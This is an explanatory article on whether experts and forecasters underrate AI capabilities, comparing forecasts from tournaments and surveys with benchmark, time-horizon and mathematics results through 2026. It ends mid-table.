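# Why informed observers underrate demonstrated AI capabilities

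## What counts as underrating an AI system

Most of the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people now argue about are built around a large language model. A company trains this program on a huge amount of text, adjusts it to follow instructions, and often connects it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. These systems have improved quickly, and people who follow the field closely disagree about how capable they are. Some hold that even well-informed people keep underrating AI, judging it less capable than public results have already shown or than results show within months. Others think people overrate AI because of marketing and excitement. Much of this dispute is empirical. It concerns whether people systematically underrate AI and, if so, who does it, about which abilities, and why.

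The word "underrating" covers three different mistakes. A person may misjudge a current system, like a mathematician who assumes that no model can prove a new theorem when one already has. A person may learn of such a proof and fail to revise their opinion. Or a person may know what today's systems can do and still forecast progress that is too slow. Researchers can detect misjudgments of a current system by asking people to predict its score on a test and then running the test. They can detect a failure to revise only if someone recorded the same people's views before and after a result. They can identify a slow forecast when its date arrives.

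How much a result should change someone's view of an AI system depends on how many other explanations for it remain. Almost none remain for a proof that a computer has checked line by line, but a high score on a test whose answers were already on the internet may only mean that the system had seen them. Even the proof establishes only that the system proved that theorem, so someone who does not conclude that it could also run a laboratory has not failed to update their view.

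Misjudgments of present systems often start from a slogan. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) examines phrases such as "just autocomplete", which reduce the whole product to one true fact about training, that the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The product may also run code, look things up and use the results in its next step. Similarly, a single bland answer is only one of a wide range of answers that the same model can give under other settings. Lin finds a corresponding error among people who take fluent prose as a sign of a mind with its own aims, and adds that researchers can hold a slogan and a technical understanding at the same time.

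Experts can underrate AI too, which is why the dispute concerns informed observers: AI researchers, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions) and experts in whatever field a test covers. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts an ordinary manager, who uses AI for searches and emails and finds it modestly useful, with an employee of the AI company Anthropic, who watches new models all day and sometimes finds them unnerving. Only the employee is an informed observer, and one with an advantage over outside experts, because the large AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them. A capability counts as demonstrated once somebody has shown it in a public, checkable result, so an outsider who gives no credit to an unreleased model may turn out to be wrong about AI but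 has not underrated a demonstrated capability.

### Benchmarks, elicitation and time horizons

A capability is what an AI system can do when prompted well and given suitable tools and time. Researchers estimate capabilities mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems. Benchmarks rank systems better than they measure the gaps between them, since ten more points may reflect a trivial or a very large gain in capability. Rankings also vary by subject. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

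Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process used by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Staff first try a model on a small practice set, where they choose the software that connects it to its tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run each of the main tasks six times and check the results for cheating. If a tester skips the practice stage and the model scores badly, nobody can tell whether the model or the setup was at fault.

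METR is best known for the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and expressed each model's ability as the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds this length by fitting a curve. If *t* is the time that a task takes a skilled person, the model's estimated chance of success is

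P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, *h* / 4^(1/*b*), which is always shorter. With *b* = 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from contractors who start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee, so someone who knew it would often need less time.

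Both the unit and the level of AI time horizons call for some caution. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so two careful people could agree about the trend and still differ twofold about current horizons.

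### Why a slow forecast does not prove a misjudged present

The distinction between level and trend also separates underestimating the rate of progress from misjudging a present system. Suppose that the best model today has a horizon of five hours and that horizons double every four months, reaching 40 hours in a year. One forecaster knows today's figure but expects horizons to double every six months, and so predicts 20 hours. Another has the rate right but believes today's figure is two and a half hours, and also predicts 20. Their forecasts alone don't show which of them misjudged the present system.

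In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, allowed for a recent speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after METR had estimated a newer model's horizon at around 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. Cotra had started from the best available measurement of present systems, so the only uncertainty was how fast they would improve.

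Even that doubt may have come too soon. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the newer model might have been barely ahead of the five-hour one. METR had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do most of the others. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

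### Capability, reliability and usefulness

People sometimes disagree about what AI can do without either side getting a fact wrong. METR found that GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One reader might conclude that GPT-5 can do two-hour software tasks, because it completed about two thirds of them at least once. Another might conclude that it can't, because only about a third were safe to hand over. They disagree because the first reader is judging capability and the second is judging reliability.

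Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure reliability independently of the average success rate. For consistency, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the other half scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0, although an ordinary benchmark would give both 50%. They also measure how well an agent handles reworded instructions and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose. Those models predate the ones of autumn 2026, so the finding may not describe the current frontier, but it shows that accuracy can rise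 without a similar gain in reliability.

Economic usefulness is a separate question from demonstrated capability. An employer wants to know whether an AI system saves money once somebody has checked its work, and whether the tasks in the test resemble the job. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve dealing with other people and lack a clear mark of success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, accepts that the METR chart measures benchmark performance but denies that it describes real work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the one Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than the one from Google's. These ratios are Naam's own reconstruction and could be well off. The argument is about usefulness, so a reader could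 accept all of it without rating any model below its test results.

### How to judge a probability forecast

A single probability forecast is hard to call wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, 20% may still have been the right figure, since one such event in five should happen. Observers can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies over many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

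The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. For an event that happened, a forecast of 20% scores 0.64, 50% scores 0.25 and 80% scores 0.04. Forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe, because someone who believes it is *p* but states *c* has an expected score of (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to the confidence of AI agents, subtracting the result from one so that higher is better.

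A forecaster can score well and still be biased, but it takes more than one bad surprise to show bias. Suppose a forecaster gives medians for ten future benchmark results. About half of the results should land above the medians, so a single high result isn't evidence of bias. If the forecaster is calibrated, the chance that all ten land above is 1 in 1,024, so if that happens, bias is the likelier explanation. However, that calculation assumes that the ten questions are independent, and questions about AI seldom are. One better training method can raise scores on ten benchmarks in the same season, and the ten surprises are then little more evidence than one. Errors in the same direction over several years and several kinds of question are much stronger evidence. A fair test also starts from questions fixed in advance, because people write essays about forecasts that failed badly, and a collection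 of those would look biased even if the full record were not.

### What AI could and could not do in December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and computers had checked the proofs step by step. Anyone who still said that AI could not produce new mathematics was underrating systems that already existed. In physics, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with solving two open theoretical problems. On software tasks with checkable answers, Cotra reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

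Performance on work inside AI companies was patchier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for inference, the running of a finished model. Doubts about whether AI could replace an office worker also had support. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own workplace, such as graphic design and research planning, and the best model averaged 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two newest leaders, met Epoch AI's standard for its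 employees.

The strong results are mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that automatic checking also makes those fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The same summary reports that METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It doesn't explain how this rating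 fits with the staff's view that none of the designs were useful.

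## How forecasts compared with results

### Early benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. On one of these, a set of mathematics problems called MATH, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected the best score to reach 12.7% by June 30, 2022, but it reached 50.3%, which they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from high-school to professional level, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the ranges in which the forecasters had 90% confidence.

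Weak incentives may account for some of this. Prizes were about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. Its members gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would pass 50.3% even by 2026. Results on the other two benchmarks were closer to the forecasts. Models did slightly better than expected at recognising actions in videos (75.3% against 73.0%) and slightly worse at classifying images altered to fool them (66.6% against 70.4%). Steinhardt had personally expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and suspected that most researchers would have too, but nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions in advance.

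A larger set of forecasts had more mixed results. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked for bias by noting where each result fell within the range that Metaculus had forecast. If forecasters are unbiased, results should land evenly across that range, and over all 69 questions they did. But forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark results and overestimate computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the stock-market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

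These forecasters expected more computing power than arrived and lower scores than AI systems achieved. A general tendency to underrate AI would not produce both errors. But Prieto doubts that all the questions were about AI. Some concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and others concerned the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends heavily on conference deadlines. Despite prize money, the average score was well below Metaculus's usual level, though about 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread probability evenly over the possible answers. When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. The result was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their range than anywhere else in its lower half.

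### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT. They forecast risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

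| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, these figures most naturally mean the probability forecasters gave to AI scoring at least as high as it did. A calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many such questions. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY is therefore an ordinary miss, but the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians, is a serious one. Still, four related questions from one period are a small sample.

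Superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underrate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

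In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the XPT gives little reason to prefer either kind of forecaster in general. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

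### The expert panel since 2025

In June 2025 FRI began a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to run until 2028. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Panelists give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasoning. Because the same people return each month, FRI can see whether they change their minds.

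LEAP's first forecasts about mathematics soon proved too low. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check. In the summer of 2025, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to have nearly mastered it by the end of 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with results. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the other members. He predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The top score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

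The panel made a similar error on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that in late 2025 the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But a reader of the institute's article pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, about three more than the median forecast for 2026 implied. Todd puts the top score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The difference may be because the benchmark's problems change over time.

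Revenue forecasts were also too low. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. According to Todd, the two companies had already passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The median forecasts for time horizons at the end of 2026 were between 3 and 4 hours at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that a model reached 3 hours 6 minutes while that survey was still open.

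Todd chose which forecasts to review, so the review is less systematic than a full scoring of the panel would be, but it does include Todd's own record. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three results fell within the predicted range or seemed likely to end up there. For the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd had predicted much slower progress than occurred. *Hurtling through 2026 (2026)* describes a similar miss. Its writer had predicted that AI would not match a ten-year-old that year at a video game as hard as Pokémon, but in June Anthropic's Fable finished such a game in about 50 hours.

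Experts in different fields made similar forecasts. When FRI compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists two groups at a time, only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, close to the 5% expected by chance. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the AI industry. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

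FRI at first misdescribed one early result. It said that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. But it had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled this scenario. Someone could be nearly certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario without thinking it has a 23% chance of happening. After readers objected, FRI reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Because this is a forecast of a vote, it should not be scored as the probability of rapid progress.

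LEAP also has some evidence on whether forecasters revise their views. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. But the question was about effects on society, so a panelist could accept the new benchmark results without changing their answer.

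### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Informed observers made some of their largest errors about mathematical research. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey. Todd reports that the median respondent in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

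How far off that forecast was depends on the exact wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which asked when AI could feasibly solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. About 250 researchers answered for each task, each giving three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 27 years, in about 2050. Even for the easier task of proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, the forecast was 22 years.

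On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In September, Todd had already counted an AI solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The Riemann proof came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the median researcher's forecast. The error is slightly larger under the definition of feasibility used in 2023, because a task counts as feasible up to a year before a laboratory completes it.

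Such survey dates, however, can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents to name the years by which a milestone would reach given probabilities, and the other half to give probabilities for given years. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. If the wording also doubled the wait in the mathematics forecast, halving that wait would move the date from 2054 to about 2039, which is still more than a decade too late.

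LEAP's experts were closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* puts the panel's figure for 2030 at 20%. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% in about 2038, roughly 12 years after the proof. The 20% for 2030 may have been reasonable. Many panelists with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore it or to distrust company announcements.

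The questions also differed in how much the AI had to do alone. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median forecast, from 17 forecasters, was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, so the Riemann proof clearly meets LEAP's wording but not Metaculus'. Someone who forecast only fully independent work could fairly say that the proof doesn't resolve their forecast.

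Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics, which makes it less likely that the one early solution was luck. Very few people had predicted this result. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, partly on the assumption that problems with known answers would be much easier for AI than those that needed new ideas.

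Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers moved the date by which they saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task from 2060 to 2047. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier, and the dates for 11 of those tasks moved later. For mathematics, Todd reports a 2024 forecast of 2054, which is no earlier than the 2023 forecast of 2050, although the two figures may come from different calculations. Respondents could therefore expect AI to match people at everything by mid-century and still give a later date for one of the abilities this includes.

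### Forecasts that were close or too high

Some forecasters did much better. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict AI's progress over the coming year, and Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, count 421 respondents. They were mostly young professionals with some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts for five benchmarks with the best scores of 2025:

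| Benchmark | Score given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

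The forecasts missed by a wide margin only on Cybench, and they were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but an unbiased group would see at least four above it nearly one time in five, even if the questions were independent. The forecasters' stated uncertainty was also fairly accurate. Those who gave 80% ranges captured the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the benchmark. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

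The almost exact forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before that announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it. The 40% forecast combines the two. Even so, these forecasters expected AI to reach 40% by the end of 2025, whereas most LEAP panelists, answering months later, expected less than 32% by the end of 2026.

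Respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

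AI researchers have also had a better record than their mathematics forecasts suggest. In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The researchers had expected progress to come sooner than it did in games and robotics and later than it did in language and programming, and these errors roughly cancelled out. A survey can therefore be unbiased on average even when most respondents are wrong about the abilities that later matter most.

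The leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three of their forecasts for 2025 as missed: Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. It also counts a 2016 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as missed. Hinton said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them, but the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Of the five forecasts that the site had settled by September 2026, only the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 succeeded.

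These cases show that prominent people have predicted dates that were too early, but not how often this happens. The site focuses on the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Some verdicts also depend on interpretation. Musk had called the outcome "increasingly likely" rather than certain, and whether agents joined the workforce in 2025 depends on how many companies must be using them for the prediction to count. Todd looked at company leaders' forecasts more broadly and considers them only slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

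*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in April 2025, was somewhat early on most measures. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, against $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario also had the largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was around $65 billion.

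Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. National output and employment seldom change quickly, so this was an easy forecast, but the result does count against anyone who predicted mass unemployment from benchmark scores. It is too early to judge the bolder forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued.

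### Which groups erred, and by how much

All of these errors concern the pace of progress, not the abilities of existing systems. Superforecasters have the weakest record on AI. In the XPT, they gave outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 10%, while the experts gave them about 25%. Superforecasters may since have caught up. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, their median date for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. AI researchers' forecasts for the hardest mathematics were about 28 years too late, though their 2016 forecasts were reasonably accurate overall. LEAP's experts were too late by roughly a decade on the same kind of problem.

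People who follow AI most closely made smaller errors, and their benchmark predictions were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted 57% of the actual rise on Cybench, 98% on FrontierMath and 127% on SWE-bench Verified, measured from the scores given in the survey. They predicted only 44% of the rise in revenue. By the same measure, Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted 13% of the first year's rise on MATH. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected progress too early, typically by up to a year.

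## Why forecasts of rapid growth come out too low

Most forecasters who underestimated future AI benchmark scores knew the current scores and wanted to be right. Many of their errors came from how they extrapolated from past progress. Todd, whose two worst forecasts were both much too slow, names two mistakes: misreading small rises in low scores, and settling halfway between a slow old trend and a fast new one. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since.

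### Small rises in low scores

A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark looks like the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd now thinks it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Log-odds make the comparison exact. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems, its log-odds are

L(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. From 2% to 4%, log-odds rise by about 0.7. From 10% to 20% they rise by about 0.8, and from 10% to 12% by only 0.2.

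The log-odds scale suits benchmarks because they mix easy and hard problems. A model that improves steadily solves a few easy problems at first, then many medium ones in quick succession, and finally the hardest few. Its score follows an S-curve, while its log-odds rise in roughly a straight line. METR's formula for the time horizon has the same form. It gives the log-odds of success on a task of length *t* as *b* × ln(*h*/*t*), so every doubling of the horizon *h* adds the same amount. If *b* is 1, that amount is about 0.7, and a model that succeeds on 2% of tasks of a given length needs one doubling to reach 4% and between five and six to reach 50%.

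The two ways of reading a score soon lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two percentage points every six months gives a forecast of 14% three years after the start, while adding 0.7 to the log-odds every six months gives 60%.

In a rough test using FrontierMath scores, the choice of starting point affected the forecast more than the choice of scale. The best score was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened in November 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend for nine more months gives about 68% on a straight line and 89% in log-odds. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and starting from that score instead gives about 53% on a straight line and 55% in log-odds. The top score reached 94% by September 2026.

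Log-odds are also unreliable at very low scores. On a test of 50 problems, the step from 2% to 4% is one more problem solved, which could be luck. A score of 0% has no finite log-odds, so forecasters can't draw a trend from it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a benchmark on which AI took four years to get from 0% to 5%, leading many people to expect real progress to take years. In log-odds, 5% is as far below 50% as 95% is above it, but nobody can predict from that distance how long the climb will take.

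Some forecasters who knew about S-curves predicted scores that were too high. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 had scored 72%, and several respondents argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve. But an S-curve is steepest at 50%, so scores were already past that point. The S-curve formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, yet all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. To reach the median forecast of 88%, one model would have had to solve more than all of those combined. The result was 81%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions held scores down that far, and thinks chance may explain the miss.

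### Halfway between two trends

Todd's other mistake was to underestimate the speed of progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace seen since 2024 would last or fall back to the older one, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two. Progress then continued at the faster pace.

METR's estimate of how fast AI capabilities are growing depends heavily on the period measured. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trends (METR 2026). The 50% time horizon had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours at the slowest of these rates and 86 hours at the fastest. A forecast of 40 hours would be wrong by more than a factor of two in either case.

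Choosing a middle number can still be reasonable, because it limits the worst error when a forecaster has to give one number and cannot tell which trend will hold. But the same doubt affects every question about AI progress, so these halfway forecasts will all be too low if the fast trend continues and too high if progress slows. A long list of low forecasts from 2025 may therefore reflect a single uncertain judgment that happened to be too low.

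Cotra's forecast of January 2026 came from the same kind of compromise. In the older METR measurements then available, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 165 days since 2023 and every 109 days since 2024. Starting from five hours, those rates lead to about 17, 22 and 47 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours and gave only a 20% chance to more than about 40, and so treated a simple continuation of the trend since 2024 as unlikely.

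The members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, stayed closer to the slow trend. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours, and the median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. If a quantity grows from *H*₀ to *H*₁ over a period *T*, its doubling time is

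*T* × ln 2 / ln(*H*₁/*H*₀)

With about 8.4 months left in the year, the experts' answer implies that the horizon doubles every 216 days (7.1 months). The superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours implies a doubling every 209 days. The table shows the horizon at the end of the year for several doubling times, starting from 1.5 hours.

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
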